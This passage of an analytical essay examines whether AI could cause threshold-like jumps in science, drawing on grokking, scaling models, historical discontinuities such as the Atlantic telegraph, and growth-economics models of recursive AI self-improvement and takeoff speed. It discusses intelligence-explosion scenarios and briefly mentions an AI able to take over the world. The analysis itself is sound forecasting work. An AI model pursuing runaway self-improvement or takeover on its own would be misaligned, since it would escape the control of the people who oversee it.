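Most of the training happens during the plateau and comparatively little during the rise, which fits the definition of a threshold well. This pattern conflicts with the condition on size that Shah and colleagues set for approximate continuity, but not with their condition on generality, since the jump in these experiments was in success on one family of problems.

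Sudden gains can also be temporary. In the experiment with the 4-billion-parameter model, continued training eventually made performance collapse. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) cites a similar finding that in-context learning (the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt) can appear during training and later fade.

### How many jumps make a smooth curve

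Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer an explanation of why the overall error of language models falls smoothly as they grow, even if individual skills arrive suddenly. They suppose that a network's knowledge comes in chunks, or quanta, each of which the network either has or lacks, and that the network learns the most frequently useful ones first. If a few are useful very often and most only rarely, each new one reduces the error by less than the one before, and the steps add up to a smooth curve.

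In a simple version, each example needs exactly one skill, and the share of examples that need the *k*th most common skill is proportional to 1/*k*². Once the network has learned the *n* most common skills, its error is the share of examples that need any other skill, which is roughly proportional to 1/*n*.

| Skills learned | Examples the network still fails | Gain from the next skill, in percentage points |
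|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 15 |
| 10 | 5.8% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 0.00006 |

Every row of the table includes a moment of sudden understanding. The second skill produces a visible step in the total, but by the hundredth skill the steps are far too small to see.

Michaud and colleagues confirmed the predicted pattern in toy datasets, but their evidence that skills in real language models follow such a distribution is tentative. In the "domino" model of *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), which also starts from discrete skills, a network learns them one after another, and each takes about the same time. Learning a hundred skills then takes ten times as long as learning ten, compared with a hundred times as long in the quantization model with the frequencies used here. The domino model seems to agree better with published results on how error falls with training and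 model size, but both models fail for some distributions of skills.

A smooth curve of total error is therefore poor evidence that each ability improves smoothly. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work that divided a language model's error by groups of examples and found abrupt improvements that the average had hidden. Total error is also a poor guide to what an ability is worth, because it weights skills by how often the training text requires them. If the 101st skill in the table were the ability to design a decisive experiment, the total error would fall by only 0.006 points when the model acquired it.

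### From one skill to a science

Whether suddenly learning one skill matters to science depends on what else the research needs. Suppose that there are 100 skills, that each research project requires ten of them at random, and that an AI needs all ten to complete the project. With 50 skills, the AI can complete 0.06 per cent of projects. With 80 it can complete 10 per cent, and with 90, 33 per cent. Its research ability grows slowly at first and then quickly, but no single skill transforms it. The 91st, for instance, adds about 4 percentage points.

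The result changes if every project also requires one particular skill and the AI acquires it last. Its research output is then zero until it acquires that skill, when all the projects become possible at once. So a sudden gain in one skill makes a jump in scientific ability likely only if much of science requires that skill and the AI already has the others. The experiments on grokking, random seeds and reinforcement learning don't show that such a skill exists. For that, the threshold argument has to rely on its claim that all the sciences use the same mental machinery.

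In the 2022 exchange, one participant proposed as a candidate the ability to write a coherent research paper that combines ideas from two disciplines. Language models of the time would have produced papers with no useful ideas. The participant thought the first model to succeed was just as likely to have five or more ideas as half an idea or one. Many fields could plausibly use this skill, and the evidence on sudden gains makes it more credible that a model could acquire it abruptly. But the example covers only writing the paper, and an AI with five good ideas would still have to test them. Darwin had his idea in 1838 and still needed years of evidence about barnacles, breeding and the distribution of species.

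## Starting a new field or technology

The second premise of the threshold argument is about starting a new field or technology, a 0-to-1 change. Such changes could be more threshold-like than improvements, even if the understanding behind them builds up slowly, as Darwin's did.

Testing this requires knowing when something began to exist. That can be easy for a machine, since an aeroplane either leaves the ground or doesn't. A science might begin with a new question, a new method, a new object of study, a community of researchers or just a name, and these can arrive decades apart. Einstein published general relativity in 1915, but *The dynamics of collaboration networks and the history of general relativity, 1925-1970* (Lalli, Howey and Wintergrün, 2021) describes it as a marginal theory until the mid-1950s, after which it became a pillar of modern physics. Physics Today's *Einsteinian ebbs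 and flows* explains that many people worked on the theory while it was marginal, but generally alone and away from the main concerns of physics. Dating the field by its theory rather than its community therefore makes it about forty years older.

A new field needs more than a name and many researchers. *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015) argues that a robust field emerges only once researchers share questions, concepts and methods that let them work together. Cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can happen near room temperature, had attracted 871 publications by more than 1,600 authors by 2005, but it never had a solid proof of principle and never became a robust field by that definition.

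### No trend before the first instance

The case for the premise is that there is no trend to extrapolate before the first instance of something, and no amount of improvement to older things will produce it. For example, another century of improvements to sailing ships would not have produced the telegraph.

The low rate of historical jumps does not directly count against this, because AI Impacts excluded cases in which a quantity first rises from zero. When a company builds its first scooter, its scooter count goes from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress by the usual measure. Every quantity that starts at zero has such a moment, and most are trivial.

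The start of a new field or technology matters only if something important starts at a high level. The first aeroplane was already 40 feet wide, but few people cared about the width of flying machines. AI Impacts considers several reasons why AGI might start at a high level on a measure people care about. It would belong to an unusually new class of things, its mature form would be extremely powerful, and it might not come in versions that work, but badly.

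AI Impacts answers that an important new ability nearly always contributes to an older, broader goal. If the first AGI had a new trait that could transform the economy, it would also cause a jump in the long-standing ability to turn resources into profit. The 0-to-1 change would then show up as an ordinary discontinuity in the broader quantity, and such discontinuities are rare. The researchers say that a counterexample would make them take the argument more seriously.

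This answer works well for technologies, which usually compete with an older way of doing the same job. It is harder to apply to pure science, because nobody has a common unit for comparing the value of a discovery in topology with that of one in genetics.

### The worse version that comes first

The main objection to the premise is that the first instance is usually poor, so usefulness climbs over the following years even though the number of working machines jumps from none to one. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano based his forecast of a slow takeoff on the expectation that a slightly worse AGI would come first and have almost as large an effect. He added that qualities people aim for, as developers do with AI's usefulness, tend to improve more smoothly than ones they ignore. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra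 Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage in September 2021, and the Yudkowsky and Christiano transcript contains his reply. He was willing to grant that a worse version would come first. He denied that it would have almost as large an effect, for three main reasons:

- **Ideas do not convert smoothly into ability.** A system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95 per cent of the ability. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, added little to earlier AI techniques but broke the trend in how well machines played.
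- **Ability does not convert smoothly into effects.** An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if regulators and factories take months. An AI that could get round those obstacles would change a great deal.
- **AI may improve itself.** A system slightly below the level needed for this could have a far smaller effect than one slightly above it.

He also gave examples from outside AI. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was close to doing so but produced no useful power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none that flew 80 per cent slower. Nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin with 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

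Some of these examples prove more than others. People use a currency largely because others use it, so the second-best one may attract almost nobody even if its design is nearly as good. The lack of a close rival to Bitcoin may therefore be better evidence about markets than about inventions. Yudkowsky also chose successes that people remember, and he accepted that an industry sometimes earns money before it develops its most important technology. The aeroplane is a stronger example because flight has a physical minimum, so an aircraft whose wings produce only 95 per cent of the lift it needs cannot take off.

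AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, fits both views. As Christiano would expect, a worse version came first. But Yudkowsky argued that only the second version was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape. How much less useful a slightly worse version is depends on the job and on what it has to replace.

### Payoff thresholds

Economic value can have thresholds even when the technology has none. Boats may improve steadily for centuries until one of them can reach the next island. AI Impacts calls this the payoff-threshold argument and answers it with an imaginary gun:

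1. Suppose that a gun becomes a hundred times as useful once its bullets travel slightly faster than 500 metres a second. Existing guns manage 100.
2. Manufacturers know that buyers would pay a hundred times as much for the faster gun, so they are willing to spend heavily to reach 500.
3. They reach it sooner than they otherwise would, perhaps in one leap, but at nearly a hundred times the cost.
4. Bullet speed has jumped, yet the buyer gets little more for each pound spent.

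On this reasoning, the things people care about most should improve more smoothly than technical measures do. AI Impacts calls this answer theoretical and does not know how well the evidence supports it. Christiano made a related argument that if a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was probably worthwhile for someone to raise half as much to train an AI that would only transform the world.

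Both arguments work only if people foresee the payoff. Gunmakers can aim for 500 metres a second only if they know something special happens there. Investors cannot bid up the cost of starting a science that nobody has imagined, and Soares thought the most important threshold in AI might well be one nobody had foreseen. The gun argument also depends on the extra cost being permanent. If most of it goes on research, manufacturers pay it once, and later guns may be both fast and cheap. Value for money would then still jump, but later than speed.

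### The Atlantic telegraph

The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, produced one of the largest jumps on record. Ships had carried every earlier message across the ocean. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* measures how fast a 140-character message could make the crossing, and by that measure the cable's gain equaled 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate.

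By other measures, the cable was a poor start. Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018) reports that Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting to President James Buchanan took 16 hours to send, or about ten minutes a word. Buchanan's 149-word reply took ten hours. At the Queen's rate, the cable could have carried about 1,500 words in ten days, roughly the time a fast steamship needed to carry sacks of letters across the Atlantic. The cable also soon failed, after six weeks of operation according to AI Impacts, or three weeks after the celebrations according to The Durango Herald.

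The cable wasn't the first telegraph, either. Samuel Morse had sent a message between Washington and Baltimore, 40 miles apart, in 1844, as American Heritage's *What Hath God Wrought?* (2025) recounts. The 1858 cable made a technology that already worked on land work under an ocean. AI Impacts expected a jump to be more likely in such a narrow measure, because it excludes systems that work only on land or over short distances. A broader measure is the amount of information a system can carry multiplied by the distance it travels. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found no jump of even ten years in that quantity between 1840 and 2015, although the page has a notice about errors that probably do not affect this conclusion.

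So far this fits Christiano's objection, which predicts a bad first version and gradual progress in the broader measure. But the second cable, in 1866, was another jump, worth 1,335 years of progress by the same measure of message speed. It lasted, and according to The Durango Herald it was profitable right away. Messages at first cost ten dollars a word with a minimum of ten words, so even the shortest cost about ten weeks' pay for a skilled workman. Businesses sent most of the messages, using codes in which one word stood for a whole message.

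The poor first version therefore delayed the useful one by eight years but did not make its arrival gradual. Customers who needed news from across the ocean within a day went from having no dependable service to having an expensive one. These early customers paid heavily for what they gained, which fits AI Impacts' answer about payoffs. People who could not afford the service got it later, as prices fell.

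### Nuclear weapons

AI Impacts counts the first nuclear weapons, in 1945, among its ten large and robust discontinuities because of how much energy they released for their weight. The Hiroshima bomb weighed about 4.4 tonnes and exploded with the force of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3,400 times its own weight in TNT.

Destruction jumped much less. In March 1945, about 300 American bombers burned some 16 square miles of Tokyo in one night, more than three times the area that the Hiroshima bomb destroyed. The new weapon hugely increased the damage one aircraft could do, but had a much smaller effect on the total damage an air force could do.

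AI Impacts says that nuclear weapons were "not obviously" a discontinuity in cost-effectiveness. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion, while bombers of the kind used over Tokyo cost roughly $600,000 each. Even if the Americans had lost all 300 bombers in the Tokyo raid, the loss would have cost less than a tenth as much as the Manhattan Project. The raid destroyed over twice as much urban area as the two atomic bombs together.

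This comparison spreads the cost of the whole Manhattan Project over only two bombs. The factories and the knowledge remained, so the next bomb did not need another such programme, and value for money rose quickly from a low start. Cost per square mile also leaves out that a single aircraft could now destroy a city, which is what made the weapon so important in politics. The payoff-threshold answer is therefore strongest for the first few bombs and weaker for the arsenal that followed.

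### How quantum computing became a field

For a science, the beginning is harder to locate. Quantum computing, which uses the behaviour of very small things to calculate in ways that ordinary computers cannot, came together over about fifteen years:

- In 1980 the physicist Paul Benioff described how a computer could work by the rules of quantum mechanics.
- In 1981 Richard Feynman argued that ordinary computers would struggle to simulate quantum systems, and that a quantum machine might do better.
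- In 1985 David Deutsch gave a general definition of a quantum computer.
- In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum method for splitting large numbers into their factors far faster than any known ordinary method. Much of the world's encryption relies on this being hard.
- In 1995 Shor showed how such a machine might correct its own errors, and Benjamin Schumacher introduced the word "qubit" for its basic unit of information.

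The field's question, object, method and vocabulary each emerged at a different time. In *The dynamics of scientific discovery*, Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008) found relevant papers going back to 1967. They report that the field lacked a unified framework until 1994–95, and that until then it grew slightly without its researchers becoming more closely connected.

Someone who expects thresholds can point to Shor's 1994 result, which gave scattered researchers a common goal. A gradualist can reply that the result depended on the earlier definitions, and that nobody had a machine to run the algorithm on. Attention to quantum computing rose fairly abruptly, but practical use was still far off.

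### When a field's researchers join up

Some studies have tried to measure the birth of fields directly. In *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009) followed eight fields: string theory, cosmic strings, cosmological inflation, carbon nanotubes, quantum computing, the brain disease scrapie and the proteins called prions, H5N1 influenza, and cold fusion. They collected each field's publications and linked any two people who had written a paper together. The successful fields began as small, separate groups. As these fields grew, most of their authors became part of one large group in which a chain of co-authors linked any two members, but this never happened in cold fusion.

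A standard model from network theory shows how this can happen. In the model, a very large number of researchers form co-author links at random, and the share who belong to the largest connected group depends on how many co-authors each has on average.

| Average number of co-authors | Share of researchers in the largest group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | almost none |
| 1 | almost none |
| 1.1 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 58% |
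| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 94% |

The largest group barely grows when the average number of co-authors rises from 0.5 to 1, but it takes in most of the field when the average rises from 1 to 2, which fits the definition of a threshold. The critical average varies in practice because researchers do not choose colleagues at random and a paper with five authors links all five at once. In 2015, Bettencourt and Kaiser measured values between 1.65 and 4.01 across nine fields.

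However, the largest group grows continuously through the critical point. In the idealised version of their model, its share of authors rises steeply from zero, so a graph would show a sharp bend rather than a gap. The horizontal axis is the number of authors, not the date. In the Bettencourt and Kaiser report of 2008, the average number of links per author rises by about 9 to 30 per cent in most fields each time the number of authors doubles. At 20 per cent per doubling, a field has to grow about 14-fold before the average doubles. A field that grows slowly could therefore take many years to pass through the transition.

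A larger test gave less uniform results. Citron and Way (2018), in *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, used software to sort 189,000 papers in condensed-matter physics into 50 topics by the words in their titles and abstracts. They checked whether co-authorship in each topic grew from small isolated groups into a loose tree of groups, and then into a dense network with many cross-links. Lee, Goh and colleagues (2010) had described these three stages in theoretical physics in *Complete trails of co-authorship network evolution*. Researchers in 22 topics went through all three stages. In 17 topics they formed only a loose large group, and in nine they showed little or no sign of joining up. The published counts leave out two topics. Some of the failures probably reflect missing papers, since ten topics in experimental physics did develop large groups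 in a fuller database.

Random collections of papers gave very different results, so the pattern is related to shared subject matter. But it also depends on treating every collaboration as permanent. When Citron and Way deleted links that authors had not renewed within two or five years, large groups formed much more slowly or not at all, although the pattern largely persisted for quantum computing with the five-year limit.

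The main difficulty for the threshold argument is that these networks show only who works with whom, and a community can join up long after somebody has had the decisive idea. Bettencourt and Kaiser also note that very large collections, such as all American patents, can go through a similar transition without being a single field. They therefore regard the transition as probably necessary for a breakthrough, but not sufficient. One cause they suggest is that young scientists move to a new institution every few years and take on new co-authors there. AI systems would not need to change jobs to combine ideas from separate groups, so they might skip this delay. For the same reason, a threshold in human collaboration is weak evidence of one in machine ability.

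### Being able to found a field

The founding of a field can be roughly dated, but the ability to found one may grow for years beforehand. Suppose that an AI system has a 1 per cent chance of founding a field in its first year of work, and that improvements double this chance every year, reaching 32 per cent in the sixth. It has about an even chance of founding at least one field within those six years. The first success will look like a sudden jump, although the underlying ability has grown steadily.

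Conversely, an AI might suddenly become able to found new sciences but found none for some time, because it lacks an instrument, the data do not exist yet, or nobody takes up its idea. A research community took about forty years to form around Einstein's theory. The date an AI founds its first field would therefore be a poor guide to when, or how abruptly, it gained that ability. Better evidence would come from giving successive systems many attempts at open problems and counting how often they produce a question or method that other researchers can use.

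## Discoveries that lead to further discoveries

According to the third premise of the threshold argument, if an AI founds a new field, discoveries in that field would lead to others. How far the chain goes depends on *k*, the average number of further discoveries that each one makes possible. Chains die out when *k* is below 1 and can grow without limit when it is above 1.

### From atomic piles to machines that design machines

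In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing compared minds to nuclear reactors, then called atomic piles. A neutron that enters a pile below critical size sets off a few reactions, which soon die away. In a pile above that size, the reactions multiply. Turing thought most human minds were below critical size, because an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. He thought a few were above it and could build a whole theory from a single idea. He asked whether the same might be true of machines.

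In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) applied a similar idea to machines that design machines. He defined learning as changing a procedure based on experience so that it tends to improve. The method for making those changes is itself a procedure, and a system might learn to improve that too. Good also wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, at which point "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". A "good enough" machine corresponds to a pile of critical size. But the explosion follows only if each improvement isn't too much harder to find than the last.

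Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, separated several processes that can make progress look discontinuous, and a sequel added recursion:

- **Cascade.** One development leads to a different one. Farming led to regular trade, trade to records of debt, and those records to writing.
- **Cycle.** The output of a repeatable process becomes its input, as when neutrons from one splitting atom split others.
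- **Insight.** One piece of knowledge makes a whole range of problems cheaper to solve, as Newton's calculus did.
- **Recursion.** A process improves whatever carries it out, as in recursive self-improvement.

Yudkowsky compared a cascade, in which one change leads to another, to falling up the stairs. He guessed that each change in our ancestors happened to open the way to the next, and that natural selection itself did not speed up. He acknowledged that this was a single case, and he thought it very hard to predict what will cascade.

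He also noted that scientific insights cascade but don't cycle. Nobody can repeat Newton's step to get a calculus twice as powerful, so each discovery has to be a new one. Economists rarely measure how many discoveries it takes to produce another, because they have no common unit for them. A constant *k* is therefore a simplification. In *Hard Takeoff*, a week later, Yudkowsky expected a discontinuity when an AI can do AI theory the way human researchers do.

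### What happens as *k* passes 1

Suppose that every discovery leads to *k* more. Those lead to *k*² more, and so on. If *k* is below 1, the total, including the first discovery, is 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*).

| *k* | Total discoveries after 10 further generations | After 50 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 10.5 | 40 | 100 |
| 1.01 | 11.6 | 66 | no limit |
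| 1.1 | 18.5 | 1,281 | no limit |

Raising *k* from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the eventual total from 2 to 2.5. Raising it by the same amount from 0.89 to 0.99 increases the total from 9 to 100, and raising it to 1 removes the limit. A smooth rise in *k* can therefore produce a sharp change in the outcome, which makes *k* = 1 a threshold.

The change takes a long time to appear, however. After ten generations, a science with a *k* of 1.01 has made only about one more discovery than a science with a *k* of 0.99. If each generation lasts five years, the two would be hard to tell apart even with fifty years of records.

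Chance makes the threshold even less sharp. If the number of follow-up discoveries varies at random around an average of 1.1, a single discovery has only about an 18 per cent chance of starting an endless chain. (The same equation gave 18 per cent for the largest group in a network of co-authors.) Ten unrelated discoveries have an 86 per cent chance of starting at least one endless chain. The chain from an AI's first discovery might therefore end even though *k* is already above 1.

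Yudkowsky illustrated the threshold with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The team withdrew a control rod in steps, and the radiation rose and then levelled off after every step but the last, which raised *k* to 1.0006. The radiation then doubled every two minutes. Fermi let the reaction run for 28 minutes, long enough for 14 doublings, or a roughly 16,000-fold increase. Had *k* been 0.9994, each neutron would have started a chain of only about 1,700. A reactor with 57 layers behaved very differently from one with 56.

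Fermi calculated in advance which layer would make the nuclear pile critical and predicted where the radiation would level off. One reader therefore objected that the story favours whoever has a precise model, and another conceded that Yudkowsky had not yet produced one for AI. The radiation levels also served as a warning, because chain reactions get longer before they become self-sustaining. A forecaster might see the same warning in science by counting how many later discoveries depended on each earlier one, but it is hard to know what to count without a common unit.

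### The time each step takes

In the 2022 exchange, Christiano argued that a model based on *k* is too simple to be meaningful in practice. He said that even very weak systems can have a *k* above 1, so the important question is how long a system takes to make a given kind of improvement.

At a *k* of 1.1, the number of new discoveries per generation doubles every 7.3 generations. That is about 36 years if a generation takes five years, and about seven weeks if it takes a week. A short generation can make up for a low *k*: with a *k* of 2 and ten-year generations, discoveries double every ten years, but with a *k* of 1.1 and one-month generations, they double in just over seven months.

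Fermi's reactor is an extreme example. At a *k* of 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,155 generations, which fitted into two minutes because the average generation lasted only about a tenth of a second. If each generation of discoveries took five years, the same *k* would double their number in nearly 6,000 years.

Discoveries do lead to other discoveries, as the third premise says, but Christiano's objection shows that the premise cannot establish a fast change without a separate claim about speed. AI may well shorten the time between discoveries, most of all in mathematics, where one result can lead to the next as soon as somebody has checked it. A biologist who has to wait a year for mice to age would gain much less from an AI that thinks of the next experiment in a minute.

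### Combinations and the capacity to examine them

Discoveries might also run out, or become too numerous to follow up. *Recombinant Growth* (1998), by the economist Martin Weitzman, treats new ideas as combinations of old ones. Ten ideas make 45 possible pairs, and 1,000 make 499,500. Suppose one pair in a thousand is useful. An idea added to 1,000 others then creates 1,000 new pairs, which lead to one further discovery on average. With more than 1,000 ideas, *k* is above 1 and rising.

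Researchers still have to examine the pairs of ideas. If they can examine 10,000 pairs a year, they will make ten discoveries a year whether there are 1,000 ideas or a million. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by the supply of possible ideas than by people's ability to turn them into something useful.

His argument can support a jump as well as a limit. People who examine 10,000 pairs a year need 50 years to examine 499,500. An AI that examined a hundred times as many a year would need six months, and discoveries would rise from ten to 1,000 a year. The jump would come from a backlog of neglected combinations, with no change in *k*. The rate would then stay the same unless the AI's capacity kept growing. The gain would be smaller if people had already picked out the most promising pairs, or if most pairs needed a laboratory test.

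*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, provides evidence that discoveries become harder to make. They measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate of some quantity, such as crop yields or the density of computer chips, by the effective number of researchers working on it. Chip density kept doubling about every two years for decades, but by the time of the study, maintaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

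Bloom and colleagues also found that research productivity halved about every 13 years in the American economy as a whole, which includes new industries. A defender of the threshold argument could reply that chips and crops are old fields and that new fields start with easy discoveries, but new fields have not been enough to stop the decline. However, people opened them one at a time, and the threshold argument predicts that AI would open many together. Discoveries can still lead to further ones despite this decline, because research productivity measures proportional gains, and a doubling of chip density adds far more transistors today than it did in 1970.

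### When the product of research is a researcher

AI research differs from work on crops or chips because its product can do more of the same work. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a standard equation from growth economics to study this feedback:

growth rate of AI technology = *δ* × *R*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

*A* is the level of AI technology, *R* is research effort and *δ* is a constant. *λ* accounts for duplicated work, so if *λ* is below 1, twice the effort produces less than twice the progress. *β* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If *R* stays fixed, the growth rate falls as *A* rises.

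Suppose that AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A* raised to the power *λ* − *β*, and it increases if *r* = *λ*/*β* is above 1. Here *r* is the return to research, the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles.

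Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated in 2024 that *r* for computer chess is 0.83. At that value, and with no duplicated work, each doubling of efficiency takes about 2.3 times as much research as the previous one. The workforce has only doubled, so each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the last. Tadepalli compares this estimate with several others. The last column below shows how long ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took a year.

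| Area of research | Estimate of *r* | Range | Years for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 20.6 |
| Efficiency of running AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 8.2 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 6.3 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 5.7 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 3.5 |

Only the range for language models is entirely above 1, and no range is entirely below it. The chess figure is some evidence that automated research would slow down, but it comes from one narrow kind of software.

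Christiano's point about speed applies here too. If the first doubling took a month instead of a year, ten doublings at the chess value would take less than two years and make AI about a thousand times as efficient, even though progress would slow throughout. A value of *r* below 1 therefore rules out self-sustaining acceleration, but a very large change is still possible.

### Crossing the threshold unnoticed

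Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the threshold with a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infectious diseases. It is calculated by taking how much a gain in AI's research ability could add to the productivity of later research, multiplying by the fraction of that benefit that survives until the next system is in use, and dividing by how much harder the gain makes further progress. When the number is above 1, a small gain grows from one development cycle to the next.

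Suppose that a gain could make later research 10 per cent more productive, that 60 per cent of this benefit survives, and that further progress becomes 8 per cent harder. The reproduction number is then 0.6 × 10/8 = 0.75. If the laboratory gets better at testing and using its AI's ideas, so that 90 per cent of the benefit survives, the number rises to 1.125 and crosses the threshold of 1, even though the AI is no more capable than before.

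It might be hard to tell when AI crosses the threshold, because when the reproduction number is just above 1, gains grow so slowly that the process looks like ordinary acceleration. In Burtsev's basic model, extra researchers and chips can also speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, so fast progress does not prove that AI has passed the threshold. The length of a development cycle also limits growth, because gains cannot grow faster per cycle than the reproduction number allows, however much research a laboratory does. With a reproduction number of 1.125 and six-month cycles, gains would take at least about three years to double.

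If firms share their gains, the industry can pass the threshold before any single firm does. With two firms, if each gain in either one leads to 0.7 further gains there and 0.4 in the other, each gain leads to 1.1 further gains in total. This is closer to Christiano's expectation that firms will share improvements than to a takeoff by one small team.

The acceleration could also end. As researchers use up the opportunities within one approach to AI, progress becomes harder and the reproduction number falls back below 1, unless a major advance opens up new opportunities. Burtsev's simulations illustrate these possibilities but do not estimate how likely they are.

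### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derive a similar condition and compare it with data. They draw AI development as a network, with an arrow from each input to each thing it helps produce. Every arrow has an elasticity, the percentage change in the output when the input changes by 1 per cent. The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities around it.

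Their main loop runs from better algorithms to more capable AI, and from more capable AI back to better algorithms. It produces a self-sustaining acceleration if the product of three quantities is above 1:

1. **The return to research.** Cunningham and colleagues set this at 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the resources that go into research have both roughly tripled each year.
2. **The effect of better AI on research effort.** They have almost no direct evidence for this, so they work out how large it would need to be.
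3. **The effect of better algorithms on AI's abilities.** They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a capability index that the research organisation Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points.

For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must roughly double research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15 per cent.

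Cunningham and colleagues compared two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In February 2025 there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting a fourfold productivity gain in a survey, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. Even if that figure were right, a fourfold gain over 16 points would be only about 9 per cent per point, compounded. A gain of 15 per cent per point would have made research more than nine times as productive.

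They conclude that AI progress is probably not yet self-sustaining, but may become so, since the effect of each point seems to be rising. The 9 per cent gain per point is an average over more than a year. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of progress in algorithms as high as tenfold a year. If research resources still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and each point would need to add only about 7 per cent, so the reported 9 per cent would be enough. But the computing power that laboratories spend on running AI researchers has recently surged, so research resources may have more than tripled. That would lower the return to research and raise the threshold.

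A self-sustaining acceleration might also be brief or narrow. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves some parts of AI development until the neglected parts limit further progress. Some parts also have natural limits. For example, software that already achieves half of its chips' maximum performance can become at most twice as efficient. AI might also become excellent at tasks with quick, reliable checks, such as making algorithms run faster, without improving as much at the less clearly defined work of other sciences. AI research would then accelerate without starting the wider chains of discovery that the threshold argument predicts.

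### Quantity and quality of AI researchers

The usual growth equation treats researchers as interchangeable units. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than an outstanding researcher such as Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Under the same equation, running more copies of a weak AI would make up for any lack of ability.

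Tadepalli's model separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. If only efficiency improves, AI does a huge amount of work on some tasks, but people still have to do the rest, which holds back progress. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more tasks, and the population of AI researchers doesn't grow. Acceleration can sustain itself only if the returns to both are above 1.

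To measure gains in AI efficiency, Tadepalli pools four estimates of how quickly the computing power needed for the same performance has fallen. The pooled estimate is a fall of about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first figure by the logarithm of the second gives a return of 1.07.

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. The method assumes that a model can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Based on how long people took to do 96 of METR's tasks, each doubling of that length automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. After allowing for the part of the trend that came from more computing power, the return is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. This is a generous measure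 of scientific ability, because founding a field may need something other than the ability to work for longer.

Tadepalli then ran the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges:

| Result | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 | 49% |
| Only capability high enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency high enough | 7% |
| Neither high enough | 7% |

The 49 per cent depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose and on the model being right, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The result that efficiency is the likelier obstacle is more robust, because efficiency had the lower of the two returns in 80 per cent of runs. Efficiency progress is also very hard to measure, and the four estimates range from about 9 per cent a year to more than threefold. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress met both conditions, compared with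 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

These results don't contradict the conclusion that AI progress is probably not yet self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback has been recently, while Tadepalli asks whether it would eventually produce an acceleration if past trends continued with no further growth in chips or staff. The answer to Tadepalli's question could be yes for years before the feedback is strong enough to make progress self-sustaining.

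### Experiments and computing power

AI researchers can make progress only as fast as they can test their ideas, and many tests involve training a model. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs. If the number of AI researchers grows but the computing power for experiments doesn't, untested ideas may pile up. Tadepalli leaves this limit out of the model but calls it one of the biggest potential obstacles to an explosion.

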